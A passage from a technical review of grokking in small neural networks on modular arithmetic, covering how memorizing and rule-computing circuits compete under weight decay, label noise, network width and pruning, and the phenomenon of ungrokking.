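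In another experiment, with only 25 training examples, the test error stayed well above the training error for about 1,500 epochs and then fell sharply. These linear networks can't memorize their noisy training examples, so Ersoy and Wiesner conclude that delayed generalization doesn't require memorization. They also suggest that the word "grokking" may cover several mechanisms. Their experiments show that a barrier can cause a long delay, but the networks have no memorizing circuit that could hand over control.

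The theory also fits poorly with the standard modular addition experiments. Nanda et al. and Varma et al. used the whole training set at every step, so there was no noise from random batches, yet their networks still grokked. If grokking were only a matter of chance escape, the network should also change little during the plateau. But excluded loss rises during the plateau on modular addition, and in Lin and Wang's experiments, the response to a brief change in weight decay became orderly long before the networks generalized.

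For ordinary grokking on modular addition, the evidence therefore favors a gradual shift inside the network that produces a sudden rise in accuracy. Near the critical dataset size, the shift may be more abrupt. The run that stayed at 55 percent for ten million epochs ended with a sudden drop in parameter norm, which looks more like a jump between two states than a slow drift. Random batch noise can't have triggered the drop, because this run had none either.

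## What happens to answers that only the memorizing circuit gives

Training examples whose labels break the rule are the most direct test of what happens to the memorizing circuit, because the network's answer to them shows which circuit determines the output. For example, if the training set for addition mod 11 labels 5 + 9 as 7, the network gets 7 from memorization and 3 from the rule.

Power and colleagues ran an early version of this test in an appendix to their 2022 report. They replaced the answers to up to 3,000 random training equations with answers from other equations. Every run reached 100 percent training accuracy at some point, so the networks stored these exceptions to the rule at least temporarily. Up to 1,000 exceptions hardly affected generalization, but larger numbers clearly hurt it. One network can therefore learn a rule along with many exceptions to it, but this experiment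 doesn't show how long the exceptions last.

### Four levels of weight decay

In October 2023, Doshi and colleagues varied the weight decay and recorded what happened to the exceptions. Their network had 500 neurons and trained for 2,000 steps on 4,704 pairs, half the table for addition mod 97. They replaced 35 percent of the labels with random ones. About 17 of these 1,646 labels would be right by chance, which leaves about 1,630 exceptions. A network that applied the rule everywhere would match only 65.4 percent of its training labels.

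| Weight decay | Name of the outcome | Answers to unseen pairs | Answers to exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Coexistence | right | the stored wrong labels |
| 5 | Partial inversion | right | some stored labels, some true answers |
| 15 | Full inversion | right | the true answers |
| 20 | Forgetting | right at first, later at chance | true answers at first, later at chance |

"Inversion" means that test accuracy is higher than training accuracy, the reverse of the usual order. The network scores lower on the training examples because some of their labels are wrong, and its correct answers to those examples count as errors.

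These weight decay settings are very strong. With a learning rate of 0.01, a weight decay of 15 removes 15 percent of each weight per step, compared with 0.1 percent in the main run of Nanda and colleagues. With no weight decay, the network still learned the rule even though 35 percent of the labels were random. Doshi and colleagues point out that this contradicts the common belief that grokking needs explicit regularization, such as weight decay, to push the network toward simpler solutions.

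Each outcome's name covers a range of behavior. All three outcomes with a lasting rule require at least 90 percent test accuracy. Coexistence also requires at least 90 percent training accuracy, so a network could lose more than a quarter of its exceptions and still qualify. Full inversion requires training accuracy below 70 percent in this set-up, so a network could keep about an eighth of its exceptions and still qualify.

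Doshi and colleagues tried 17 training set sizes and 19 shares of random labels at each level of weight decay. With more data, the network could learn the rule despite a larger share of wrong labels. With very little data or very many wrong labels, it memorized all its training examples and answered unseen pairs at chance. Even then, the network may contain parts of the rule. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* reports 95.8 percent accuracy from idealized models based on the weights of networks that scored 0.40 percent.

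### Two answers compete on each exception

Doshi and colleagues plotted all 97 logits for four exceptions at each of three levels of weight decay to see how the network came to output either the stored label or the true answer. Each plot had two peaks, one at the stored label and one at the true answer. Without weight decay, the stored label had the higher peak. At a decay of 5, the peaks were about equally high, and at 15, the stored label's peak was much lower.

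The rule therefore contributes to the output even on pairs where the network gives the stored answer. Four examples per setting is a small sample, but *Reason to Rote* found something similar in small language models doing four-digit addition. When these models gave a memorized wrong answer, they still computed the intermediate results of the correct addition, and the memorized answer depended on that computation. To store an exception, the network must then outweigh the rule's answer on that one input.

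### The exceptions outlast the wrong answers on unseen pairs

With regularization, the network first grokked, reaching high accuracy on both training and unseen pairs. It applied the rule to new inputs but still gave the stored labels for its exceptions. Later, training accuracy suddenly fell from 100 percent to about 65 percent, while test accuracy stayed high.

In the toy model of Varma and colleagues, an exception and an unseen pair change their answers at the same moment, when the two circuits are equally strong. The real networks dropped their arbitrary answers on unseen pairs first. The training loss probably explains the difference. It does nothing to maintain the memorizing circuit's arbitrary scores on unseen pairs, but it keeps raising the score of an exception's stored label. This push gets stronger as the score of the rule's answer rises, because the error on the exception rises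 too. A single number for the memorizing circuit's strength can't describe this, since the circuit can lose influence on unseen pairs while keeping it on exceptions.

Like the jump in test accuracy, the sudden drop in training accuracy doesn't require a sudden change inside the network. If the gap between the two peaks is similar for most exceptions, a steady change will flip many of them at about the same time. Doshi and colleagues describe the training dynamics as an open question, so the timing of the second stage hasn't been fully explained.

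At a decay of 20, the network went through these stages and then lost the rule too. Its weights kept shrinking toward zero, and accuracy fell to chance on every kind of pair. Doshi and colleagues saw this only in networks that had grokked. They suggest it happens because the networks' neurons square their input, so when the weights shrink, the gradient that supports the rule shrinks faster than the weights do. The collapse happened only with adaptive optimizers, which rescale the gradient for each weight. Ordinary gradient descent would settle where the gradient and the decay balance.

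### The price of an exception

The loss rewards the network for every exception it reproduces, so why does it give them up? Weight decay puts a price on the weights that store each one. Suppose there are *N* training examples, the training loss is their average, and α is the strength of the decay. An exception then survives only if

(loss with the rule's answer − loss with the stored label) / *N*  >  (α/2) · (norm² with the exception − norm² without it)

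The left side is the reduction in loss from storing the exception, and the right side is the weight decay penalty for storing it. The inequality is an illustration, and no one has measured it in these networks.

A hypothetical example shows why a network loses the exceptions before it loses the rule. Suppose it trains with squared error on 1,000 pairs, of which 650 have correct labels and 350 are exceptions. Storing each exception adds 1 to the squared norm, and the rule adds 50.

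If the network gives the rule's answer on an exception, it outputs 1 for that answer, where the target is 0, and 0 for the stored label, where the target is 1. The squared error is 2, so storing the exception reduces the loss by 2/1,000, or 0.002. The penalty for storing it is α/2, so exceptions stay stored only if α is below 0.004.

Compared with a network that always outputs zero, the rule removes an error of 1 on each of the 650 correct pairs and adds an error of 1 on each of the 350 exceptions. This lowers the average loss by 300/1,000, or 0.3, while the rule's weights add a penalty of 25α. The network therefore keeps the rule until α reaches 0.012, but it loses the exceptions once α passes 0.004. The exceptions are lost first because the weights for each one reduce the loss on only one pair, while the weights for the rule reduce it on hundreds.

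In a real network, exceptions share weights, so storing some of them probably adds less to the penalty than storing others. This could explain partial inversion, in which only some exceptions survive. The inequality also assumes that training minimizes the sum of loss and penalty. Doshi and colleagues used AdamW, which rescales the gradient but applies the decay separately, so it doesn't minimize exactly this sum.

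Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, derived a condition of this kind exactly for simpler learners. Each input is a long list of random numbers, and the correct label is +1 or −1, depending on which side of a hidden plane the input lies. A fraction of the training labels are random, and the learner has to reproduce these as well as find the plane. It minimizes a training loss plus a weight penalty of strength λ. With squared error, its output on a training example with label *y* is

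output = (ω + *V*·*y*) / (1 + *V*)

Here ω is in effect the output that the other examples would produce, and *V* is how far the example's own label pulls the output toward itself. If the label is +1 and ω is −0.8, the learner reproduces the label only if *V* is greater than 0.8. The learner gets 16 percent of the random labels wrong if *V* equals the typical size of ω (its standard deviation), and 2.3 percent wrong if *V* is twice that size.

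The pull has two parts:

*V* = (part from the features that learn the rule) + μ⋆²/λ

The quantity μ⋆² measures the nonlinear part of the learner's features, which is the spare capacity for storing random labels. Doubling the weight penalty halves the second term, but doubling μ⋆² as well restores it. A learner with more spare capacity can therefore keep its exceptions under a stronger penalty.

A linear learner has no such spare capacity. As λ increased, its memory for the random labels steadily worsened, while its accuracy on the rule was best at a middle value. No setting did well on both. One of the nonlinear learners reproduced nearly all the random labels and still learned the rule well. These learners use fixed features, and the theory covers only the end of training, not the delay or the handover. In image experiments by Farné and colleagues, the two goals conflicted much less in deeper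 networks that learned their own features.

The spectral theory of Pracher and colleagues suggests the same conclusion. If the difference between a stored label and the rule's answer is one of the patterns in their formula, the network gives the stored label instead of the rule's answer only when less than half of that pattern is missing from the output. This requires the pattern's strength Λ to be greater than *D*λ. This is an extrapolation, because they trained their networks only on correct labels.

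### Loss function, activation, dropout and batch size

Doshi and colleagues repeated the experiment with many variations in the set-up. Modular multiplication gave almost the same results as addition, but other changes had larger effects.

With cross-entropy loss, the network needed much more regularization to learn the rule and correct its labels. Inversion occurred only in a narrow range of weight decay, and stronger decay prevented the network from fitting its training set. The forgetting stage also disappeared. The inequality may explain why exceptions are harder to remove with cross-entropy. In the example above, giving the rule's answer on an exception produces a squared error of at most 2, however confident the network is. The cross-entropy loss has no upper limit, because it grows as the rule's answer scores further above the stored label.

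Each neuron in the main network applied an activation function that squared its input. With ReLU, a common activation that replaces negative values with zero, the network needed stronger regularization to grok. Weight decay had similar effects, except that forgetting disappeared again. In one-layer transformers and networks with an extra hidden layer, stronger weight decay also favored the rule over the exceptions. Only weight decay led to full inversion in these larger designs.

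Dropout also made the main network lose its exceptions. Doshi and colleagues attribute this to the redundancy with which the network stores the rule. Modular addition with modulus 97 needs at most 49 frequencies, so a layer of 500 neurons can hold many copies of each. Losing a few neurons does little harm to the rule, but it can remove a stored answer that depends on them. Very high dropout left the network with too little capacity to learn either the rule or all the exceptions. ReLU networks reached this point at moderate dropout, and those with an extra hidden layer often couldn't memorize their training set with even 5 percent dropout.

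Smaller batches had a similar but milder effect, with the network correcting more wrong labels even without weight decay or dropout. The researchers attribute this to noise in the gradient, which favors simpler solutions. Batch normalization also led to inversion in the main network.

They also trained a four-layer network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with some wrong labels. Suitable weight decay again made the network ignore the wrong labels and classify new digits well, but very strong decay made training fail. Dropout reduced accuracy on both the training and the test images. The effect of weight decay therefore extends beyond modular arithmetic, although nobody can identify the generalizing circuit for digits as precisely as the one for modular arithmetic.

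In October 2026, Wang, Yao and colleagues reported an independent repeat in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*. They trained networks with 2,000 neurons on 80 percent of the table for modulus 113, with 10 percent random labels, using cross-entropy loss and GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU.

| Weight decay | Correct training labels | Wrong training labels | Unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | learned | kept | all wrong |
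| 0.0001 | learned | kept | nearly all right |
| 0.0005 | learned | lost | right |
| 0.001 | not learned | not learned | not learned |

As in the earlier experiment, as decay increases, the network first keeps its exceptions, then loses them, then loses everything. The main difference is that this network learned no rule at zero decay. The decay values aren't comparable, because Wang and colleagues used an optimizer that includes the decay in the gradient. They report that AdamW needs about a thousand times as much decay for a similar effect.

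In another run, with ReLU and 30 percent wrong labels, Wang and colleagues tracked how strongly the neurons active on each training pair favored its label over the other answers. This score rose quickly early in training, for both correct and wrong labels, and then slowly declined. Training accuracy also rose early and later fell, which they attribute to weight decay. This fits the two-stage course that Doshi's group found with squared error. However, the score can't distinguish the two circuits on correctly labeled pairs, because both favor the same answer.

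### Wider networks keep their exceptions

If exceptions disappear because storing them takes too much of a network's capacity, a larger network should be able to keep them. In May 2026, Liu and Lu tested this on addition mod 113, using networks 17 to 4,097 neurons wide. They trained for 200,000 epochs with cross-entropy loss, and their main networks used ReLU.

The narrowest networks couldn't store all the wrong labels and often gave the true answer instead. Wider networks stored more wrong labels, but test accuracy fell near the width where they could just fit the whole training set. Beyond that width, test accuracy improved again, while the networks still stored every wrong label. This rise and fall of the test error is called double descent. It probably happens because the rule and the wrong labels have to share limited capacity near that width, and extra neurons provide more room for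 both.

With stronger weight decay, a network had to be wider to store all its labels. A network wide enough to keep the exceptions under weaker decay could therefore be too narrow under stronger decay. This matches the formula of Farné and colleagues, in which more spare capacity can offset a stronger penalty, though they measure capacity by the type of feature rather than the number of neurons.

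Whether the network stores the wrong labels also affects its confidence on unseen pairs. Suppose 30 percent of the training labels are wrong and the network stores none of them. Because it treats the mislabeled pairs like any others, its training loss is lowest when it gives the rule's answer a probability of 70 percent on every pair. All its test answers can then be right, but its test loss will be 0.36. A network that stores each wrong label separately can give the rule's answer a probability near 100 percent on all other pairs. Liu and Lu found lower test loss in the wider networks, and they explain it in much the same way.

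Greater width didn't help every type of network equally. With squaring or GELU as the activation function, test accuracy leveled off below 100 percent as the networks grew. Liu and Lu suggest that the symmetry of these functions limits how a network can store exceptions without disturbing the rule. Earlier experiments by Doshi and colleagues fit this pattern. With squaring, a network of 5,000 neurons generalized slightly worse than one of 500, but with ReLU the wider network did much better. Without weight decay, some of the 500-neuron networks with squaring lost part of their exceptions when the training set was large, but the 5,000-neuron networks never did. Some partial inversion is therefore probably caused by having too few neurons rather than by weight decay.

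A network's design can also make it impossible to learn certain exceptions. Liu and Lu trained networks that use the same weights for both inputs and so must give the same answer to 5 + 9 and 9 + 5. If the training set labels 5 + 9 as 7 and 9 + 5 as 3, such a network can't reproduce both labels at any width. With random wrong labels, these networks never reached coexistence, and test accuracy rose and fell irregularly as they got wider. When the researchers gave both orders of a pair the same wrong label, wide networks could store every exception, and generalization improved with width again. Stronger weight decay also helped when the wrong labels were asymmetric, because it made the networks ignore labels they couldn't fit.

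### Wrong labels get a head start

Liu and Lu found that, in the first epochs of training on modular addition, accuracy rose slightly sooner on the wrong labels than on the correct ones. This happened in narrow and wide networks and with four different optimizers, and the gap was larger when fewer labels were wrong. The networks still learned the rule much later, as in ordinary grokking.

Liu and Lu relate this to the gradient. Each training step follows the sum of the gradients from the correct and the wrong labels. A group's loss falls quickly if its own gradient points in the same direction as this sum:

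speed per example = (group's gradient · total gradient) / number of examples in the group

At the start of training, the two groups' gradients partly conflicted, but each step still reduced the loss on both. The loss per example fell faster for the wrong labels. The researchers expect the effect to weaken or disappear with small batches, because each batch contains different wrong labels and the steps that help one set don't help the next.

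Wang and colleagues trace the wrong labels' head start to the addition table. Early in training, learning one example helps the network learn another if the two share an input and a label. Two correct examples never share both, because adding different numbers to the same input gives different answers mod 11. But if 5 + 9 has the wrong label 7, it shares an input and the label with two correct examples, 5 + 2 = 7 and 9 + 9 = 7. Training on those examples connects the inputs 5 and 9 with the answer 7, which also helps the network store the wrong label.

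Wang and colleagues calculated the average number of such matches for a full table with modulus *P* and a fraction ε of random labels:

matches for a wrong label = 2(1 − 1/*P*)

matches for a correct label = 2ε(1 − 1/*P*)

With *P* = 113 and 10 percent random labels, a wrong label has 1.98 matches on average and a correct one has 0.20. The difference shrinks as the share of wrong labels grows, which agrees with the larger gap Liu and Lu saw at low noise.

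The evidence that wrong labels get a head start is weaker for other tasks. Liu and Lu cite a network trained on handwritten digits with 5 percent wrong labels. After one epoch, it matched 10.87 percent of the wrong labels and 2.86 percent of the correct ones. But a network that had memorized nothing could produce the same figures. If each wrong label is one of the nine incorrect digits, a network that is right on 2.86 percent of images would match about (1 − 0.0286)/9, or 10.8 percent, of the wrong labels by chance. After the second epoch, Liu and Lu's network matched 46.29 percent of the correct labels, and the same calculation gives 6.0 percent for the wrong ones, close to the measured 6.47 percent. These results don't show that the network had memorized any wrong labels, so the head start may be specific to tasks like modular addition.

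## Whether the memorizing circuit is deleted, reused or hidden, and whether it can return

When a network gives the rule's answer on every pair, the weights that stored the memorized answers may have shrunk to almost nothing, or the same neurons may now compute the rule. The stored answers may also remain but have too little influence to change the output. Test accuracy is the same in all these cases, but memorization could return much more easily in some than in others. Researchers tell them apart by removing parts of the trained network and seeing which answers change.

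### Removing neurons by their IPR score

Doshi and colleagues trained networks on addition tables with 35 percent random labels. They ranked each network's 500 neurons by inverse participation ratio (IPR), which measures how periodic a neuron's weights are, and removed them one at a time. As they removed neurons, they measured accuracy on the correctly labeled training pairs, the wrongly labeled ones and the unseen pairs.

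One of these networks, trained without weight decay, got unseen pairs right and also reproduced its exceptions. Removing its least periodic neurons first steadily lowered accuracy on the exceptions, while accuracy on all other pairs stayed high. Removing the most periodic neurons first lowered accuracy on unseen pairs, but the network kept reproducing its exceptions. The least periodic neurons therefore stored the exceptions, and the most periodic ones computed the rule.

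Removing the periodic neurons also hurt performance on the correctly labeled training pairs, and did so before it hurt performance on the exceptions. The network had probably memorized the correctly labeled pairs less firmly, because the rule already supplied their answers. If so, it had partly switched from memorization to the rule on those pairs, even though it still memorized the exceptions.

Many neurons were unnecessary for the rule. In another experiment, with mild weight decay and widths from 500 to 10,000 neurons, the number of neurons needed to preserve generalization grew more slowly than the width, so a wider network could lose a larger share of its neurons without getting worse on unseen pairs.

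### Memorizing neurons that become periodic

Without weight decay, the IPR scores formed a low group and a high group. At a weight decay of 5, where the network kept only some of its exceptions, the scores shifted upward. At 15, where it gave the true answer on nearly all of them, the low group had almost disappeared. Dropout had a similar effect. Since every network had 500 neurons, Doshi and colleagues conclude that weight decay and dropout convert memorizing neurons into generalizing ones.

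The comparison uses separately trained networks, so it doesn't show a neuron changing from one function to the other. Better evidence comes from a network trained only on correct labels. Its IPR scores were low before grokking and high afterward, and the researchers plotted one neuron whose weights were irregular before grokking and periodic afterward. The network already fitted its training pairs when the scores were low, so the neurons that became periodic had presumably helped to store those pairs.

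Reuse makes sense for this task because additional periodic neurons make the rule more accurate. In the formula for networks that square their inputs, the unwanted terms cancel only approximately, and the error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of neurons. In the three-position parity task, which needs only a few neurons, the neurons that had dominated during memorization died out.

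Yang (2026), in *Where Grokking Happens*, looked for reuse at the level of whole layers. Yang trained two-layer transformers on addition mod 47 and compared each network at two points, the last at which it had memorized its training set but still did badly on unseen pairs, and the first at which it generalized reliably. To measure a component's contribution, Yang replaced its output with its average output and calculated how much information about the right answer the network lost. The loss depends on which other components are working, so Yang averaged it over all combinations of them, which gives the component's Shapley value.

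Between the two moments, every type of component became more useful on unseen pairs. After Yang subtracted the change in control networks that had too little data to generalize, the gains were 0.99 bits per pair for the embedding, 1.01 for attention and 0.85 for the neuron layers. All three were positive in all 12 pairs of networks.

In another 2026 account, Hidajat and colleagues had predicted that the neuron layers memorize first and attention generalizes later. Contrary to the first part of this prediction, Yang found that attention already contributed 0.33 bits more per training pair than the neuron layers during memorization. The change was in how the network represented numbers. After grokking, removing a fixed set of frequencies did 2.8 bits more damage per unseen pair than before, but only 1.1 bits more per training pair.

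Yang concludes that grokking recodes an existing circuit rather than switching from one module to another. The experiment rules out a simple move between layers in these networks, but some neurons within a layer could still fade as others take over.

### What weight decay deletes

A network can reuse neurons and still delete what they stored. In the fully trained network of Nanda and colleagues, hundreds of neurons were still active, and most neurons followed a single key frequency. But the weights from neurons to logits consisted almost entirely of ten shared patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five key frequencies. Everything else accounted for less than 0.55 percent of the weights' norm.

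This also helps explain the falling effective rank that Mehendale and Chopra measured. At step 5,000, before any of their transformers had generalized, the 29 that would later grok needed an average of 73.5 directions to carry 99 percent of the squared strength of the weights into the neurons, compared with 75 for the one that had the same weight decay but never grokked. The difference grew only later, as the grokking networks lost directions. A network can lose directions without losing neurons if neurons that had different weights come to have similar ones.

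### Neurons that batch normalization turns down

Batch normalization can suppress memorizing neurons without changing them much. It rescales each neuron's output using the average and spread of that output over the current batch of examples, then applies two learned numbers:

new output = γ · (output − average) / spread + β

The multiplier γ sets how strongly a neuron affects the next layer. Doshi and colleagues trained networks with and without batch normalization on 65 percent of the addition table, with 20 percent random labels and batches of 64 examples. The IPR scores were similar in both, and many low-scoring neurons remained. But with batch normalization, low-scoring neurons had small multipliers and high-scoring ones had large multipliers. They describe this as a form of pruning that the network learns from the data.

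The low-scoring neurons survived even in networks that gave the true answers on their exceptions. But small batches also favor the rule, so the multipliers may not be the only reason for those answers. Doshi and colleagues did not test suppression directly by raising the small multipliers again to see whether the stored labels came back. Their evidence for suppression is the correlation between the multipliers and the scores.

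The effect also depends on the network's design. Networks with batch normalization kept their exceptions when they had an extra hidden layer and used ReLU. The multipliers still followed the IPR scores near the output, but not near the input, where very low-scoring neurons remained. Doshi and colleagues think this is why the networks kept their exceptions. Layer normalization, a related method that rescales across neurons instead of across examples, did not turn down the memorizing neurons.

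### Stored labels behind the true answers

The clearest evidence of hidden memorization comes from the network with a weight decay of 5. It reproduced the training labels of some exceptions and gave the true answer on others. When Doshi and colleagues removed its most periodic neurons, it reproduced more of the training labels. They did not train the network further, so the labels that reappeared must already have been stored in its weights but outweighed by the rule.

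Suppose the training set mislabels 5 + 9 mod 11 as 7, when the correct answer is 3. If the periodic neurons give 3 a logit of 5 and the memorizing neurons give 7 a logit of 4, the network answers 3. Removing a third of the periodic neurons might lower the logit for 3 to 3.3, and the network would then answer 7. The memorizing neurons still stored the wrong label even when the network answered correctly.

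At a weight decay of 15, the same procedure raised accuracy on the exceptions only slightly, and only once most of the neurons were gone. Doshi and colleagues attribute this to there being very few low-scoring neurons left. The logits for exceptions still had a small peak at the stored label, so some trace of the stored labels survived. But the remaining neurons couldn't reproduce most of the labels, even without competition from the rule.

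These two networks show that the same answers can come from different internal states. When a network gives the true answer on an exception, the stored label may be gone, or it may still be there but narrowly outweighed by the generalizing neurons. Removing those neurons can distinguish the two cases, which accuracy alone can't do.

### What remains in a finished network

A network trained only on correct labels has no mislabeled examples that could reveal hidden memorization. In the finished network of Nanda and colleagues, removing everything from the logits except the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70 percent, from 2.4 · 10⁻⁷ to 7.2 · 10⁻⁸, so something that slightly hurts performance remains after cleanup. The reduction was between 70 and 74 percent in four more networks with different starting weights.

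The effect is large only in relative terms, and removing the remainder changes no answers. If all pairs were alike and all wrong answers had equal logits, the original loss would correspond to a logit lead of about 20 for the right answer, and removing the remainder would raise that lead to about 21.2.

This remainder may come from the rule rather than from memorization, because the rule leaves by-products when the network multiplies waves inexactly. For example, each attention head applies a curved function to its scores, although the algorithm would work better with a straight line. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the curve with the best-fitting line, the loss fell by 12 percent. The simplest explanation is that the curve had made the multiplication less exact, though the change might also have disturbed stored answers.

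Restricting each neuron to the terms the addition formula needs lowered the loss more, by 77 percent. Most of what this removes could also be error in computing the rule.

Neurons that don't look periodic can help the network generalize. In networks with little or no weight decay, Doshi and colleagues found that neurons with low periodicity scores both stored labels and canceled some of the unwanted terms that the periodic neurons produced. This canceling hardly affected accuracy but clearly affected the loss. With strong weight decay, the periodic neurons did the canceling themselves, using weaker waves at additional frequencies. A component outside the main frequencies can therefore belong to the generalizing circuit.

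Comparing the remainder's effect on training pairs and unseen pairs would help identify what it is. Stored answers help on training pairs and are useless or harmful elsewhere, so removing them should raise the training loss and lower the test loss. By-products of the rule should affect both groups similarly. The 70 percent figure doesn't distinguish between these possibilities, so it shows only that something remains after cleanup.

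### Two circuits in the same neurons

The pruning experiments suggest that the two circuits occupy different neurons. In May 2026, Liu and Lu tested this more strictly on single-layer networks trained with up to 80 percent of the labels wrong. They compared two ways of extracting the rule: splitting each neuron's weights and selecting whole neurons.

The first method, frequency filtering, splits the network into two, each with the same neurons as the original. It finds the strongest frequency in each neuron's output weights. One network keeps only that frequency in all three of the neuron's weight lists, and the other keeps the remaining frequencies.

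The network of clean waves got nearly every unseen pair right, even when 80 percent of the training labels were wrong. The network made from the rest still fitted the wrong labels but did poorly on unseen pairs. The original network had learned the rule, but what it had stored to fit the wrong labels masked it.

The shifts of the waves in the trained weights are evidence that the filter didn't create the rule, even though it forces every neuron to be periodic. For a neuron to contribute to addition, the shifts of its two input waves must add up to the shift of its output wave. The filter doesn't impose this relation, yet the trained weights approximately satisfied it. The match worsened as the share of wrong labels grew, but remained good enough for the filtered network to work.

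Liu and Lu also replaced ReLU after training, either with squaring or with a mirror image of ReLU. These changes preserved or improved accuracy on unseen pairs and reduced accuracy on the wrong labels. The stored labels evidently depend more on the exact shape of the activation function than the rule does.

Their second method keeps or removes whole neurons. They ranked neurons by IPR and also by a new score that doesn't require the rule to be periodic:

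strength = largest output weight · φ(largest first-input weight + largest second-input weight)

Here φ is the activation function, and "largest" means largest in absolute value. The score estimates the most a neuron could add to any logit. Liu and Lu kept the highest-ranked neurons, choosing the number that gave the best accuracy on a separate set of correctly labeled pairs.

Both scores gave similar results on addition. Selection improved accuracy on unseen pairs, mainly when few labels were wrong, but much less than filtering did. Even filtering the selected neurons didn't match filtering the whole network, so the discarded neurons must have contained part of the rule. (On multiplication, where the weights aren't periodic in the original order of the numbers, the strength score helped noticeably and IPR didn't.)

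The filter shows directly that the same neurons can carry a wave for the rule and irregular weights for the wrong labels. In wide networks, the neurons selected for the rule didn't overlap with the smallest group of low-ranked neurons that could reproduce the wrong labels, but this doesn't contradict the filter result. Each group only had to be good enough at one task, so its neurons may also have done other things, and neurons outside it may also have mattered.

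Filtering has limits too. The outputs of the two new networks don't add up to the output of the original, because the original applies ReLU to the sum of its inputs, while the new networks apply it to each part separately. If the wave gives a neuron an input of 3 and the rest gives −2, the original neuron outputs 1, but the two separate neurons output 3 and 0, which add up to 3. The method also requires knowing that the rule consists of waves.

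It separated the circuits less cleanly in a transformer, where Liu and Lu kept the 20 strongest frequencies in the last layer. Accuracy on unseen pairs rose from 76.8 to 87.8 percent, but the network still reproduced 36.8 percent of its wrong labels. This is not surprising, because keeping 20 of the 56 frequencies would preserve more than a third of the height of a stored answer spread evenly over all of them.

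Doshi and colleagues had an easier task than Liu and Lu. Their network without weight decay had fewer wrong labels and already got unseen pairs right, so removing the low-scoring neurons only had to preserve that accuracy. Liu and Lu had to recover a rule that the output didn't show. The two studies also used different loss and activation functions. Some networks may therefore separate the circuits more than others, but successful pruning in one network doesn't show that each neuron belonged to a single circuit.

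The accurate idealized models in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, including some based on networks that never grokked, also support the idea of a hidden rule. The study interprets grokking as sharpening a structure already present during memorization.

### Subnetworks that generalize sooner

Other researchers describe the generalizing circuit as a distinct subnetwork. In *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023) trained a network on addition mod 67 until it generalized, then kept only the largest 40 percent of its weights. They reset those weights to their starting values and retrained the smaller network. It learned the training pairs and the unseen pairs at almost the same time.

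Subnetworks taken from the original network before it had generalized did not fully generalize. The delay before generalization remained in a full network with the same starting norm and in equally sparse networks produced by other pruning methods. Minegishi and colleagues conclude that which connections remain is the important factor. They also found that the set of largest weights changed rapidly as test accuracy rose.

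This is good evidence that some connections suit the rule better than others. But the method selects individual weights, not neurons, so the chosen subnetwork can include neurons that also store answers. Resetting the weights also erases everything the network had learned except the choice of connections.

In another experiment, they turned a memorizing network into a generalizing one by choosing which connections to keep, without changing any weight. This doesn't prove that training had put a generalizing subnetwork there, because earlier work had shown that even random networks contain subnetworks that perform well. Liu and Lu's filtering results are more persuasive on this point, because the relation between the waves' shifts is a specific product of training.

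### Ungrokking

A grokked network returns to memorization when it trains further on a dataset smaller than the critical size. Varma and colleagues predicted this effect, called ungrokking, from their account of efficiency.

To test this prediction, they trained transformers on the complete table for addition mod 113 until every answer was right. They then kept training them on a small part of the table and, once training had settled, measured accuracy on the remaining pairs. This second stage included no new examples or changed labels, so ungrokking differs from ordinary catastrophic forgetting, in which a network usually loses an old skill while learning something new.

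In one set of runs, the researchers trained on sets of seven sizes, from 390 to 1,494 pairs (3 to 12 percent of the table), with ten random seeds for each size. With the smallest sets, test accuracy fell from 100 percent to a low level, while training accuracy stayed perfect. With somewhat larger sets, test accuracy settled at intermediate values. Across more finely spaced sizes, final test accuracy changed sharply from high to nearly zero. As in grokking, accuracy changes sharply even though the logits change gradually.

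As Varma and colleagues had predicted, the training-set size at which accuracy dropped did not depend on the strength of the weight decay, and the curves for different strengths almost coincided. Whether exceptions survive, however, depends heavily on weight decay, because there the penalty trades off against the loss.

Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment on nine other tasks, including more modular arithmetic and composing permutations. After 100,000 further steps on a reduced training set, test accuracy had often fallen to nearly zero. For most of the tasks, the training-set size at which accuracy dropped did not depend on weight decay. Ungrokking therefore occurs beyond modular addition, but the evidence still comes from small tables with exact rules.

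Networks that began with the rule needed less than half as many pairs to settle at about 70 percent test accuracy as a network that began with random weights. So a network can keep much of a rule with less data than it would need to find it. The comparison includes only one network trained from random weights, but it is consistent with Varma and colleagues' finding that networks had lower training losses when they started from the rule.

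### An old circuit or a new one

The ungrokking experiment wasn't designed to test whether the old memorizing circuit returns or the network memorizes its examples again from the beginning. The networks first trained on the whole table, and Nanda and colleagues found that networks trained on at least 60 percent of the table learned the rule without a delay. The networks that later ungrokked may therefore never have had a strong memorizing circuit to revive.

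Weight decay also makes the memorizing circuit unlikely to return after long training. Nanda and colleagues' main run continued for 26,000 steps after cleanup, long enough for weight decay to shrink a weight by a factor of about 200 billion if nothing else maintained it. Memorized answers could survive only in weights that the loss still maintained, for example because the rule also used them. If memorization returned after such a run, the network would probably have had to relearn the answers.

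A memorizing circuit can return if weight decay has not fully removed the stored answers. In Doshi and colleagues' experiments, a network that had lost only some of its memorized exceptions recovered more of them when its periodic neurons were removed, without any further training. A network trained with stronger weight decay recovered very few.

Memorization can also take a different form when it returns. This seems to have happened in Prakash and Martin's digits network, which trained without weight decay and lost much of its test accuracy long after grokking. They saw a similar collapse in a transformer trained on modular addition. To compare the weights before grokking and after the collapse, they used an exponent α that measures how unevenly strength is distributed among a layer's directions. A lower α means a few directions are much stronger than the rest.

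In the digits network, α averaged 4.0 before grokking, 2.9 at peak test accuracy and 1.1 after the collapse. The late weights also contained outliers that remained visible even after the researchers shuffled the entries of the weight matrix. Some of these corresponded to individual training examples. They mostly arose late in training, which suggests that the network had developed a new kind of memorization. However, a change in overall statistics doesn't rule out that some older stored answers survived, and training without weight decay differs from ungrokking.

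No experiment has yet settled whether the old memorizing circuit returns during ungrokking. To test this, researchers could train a network on part of the table until it memorizes and then groks, and make it ungrok by training it further on a subset of the same pairs. They could record its wrong answers on unseen pairs before grokking and again after ungrokking. With 113 possible answers, two unrelated memorizing circuits would agree on about 1 percent of these pairs. Much higher agreement would suggest that the old circuit had returned, provided that a network with different starting weights, trained on the same pairs, didn't produce the same wrong answers too.

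## How far the results carry to larger models and learned dispositions

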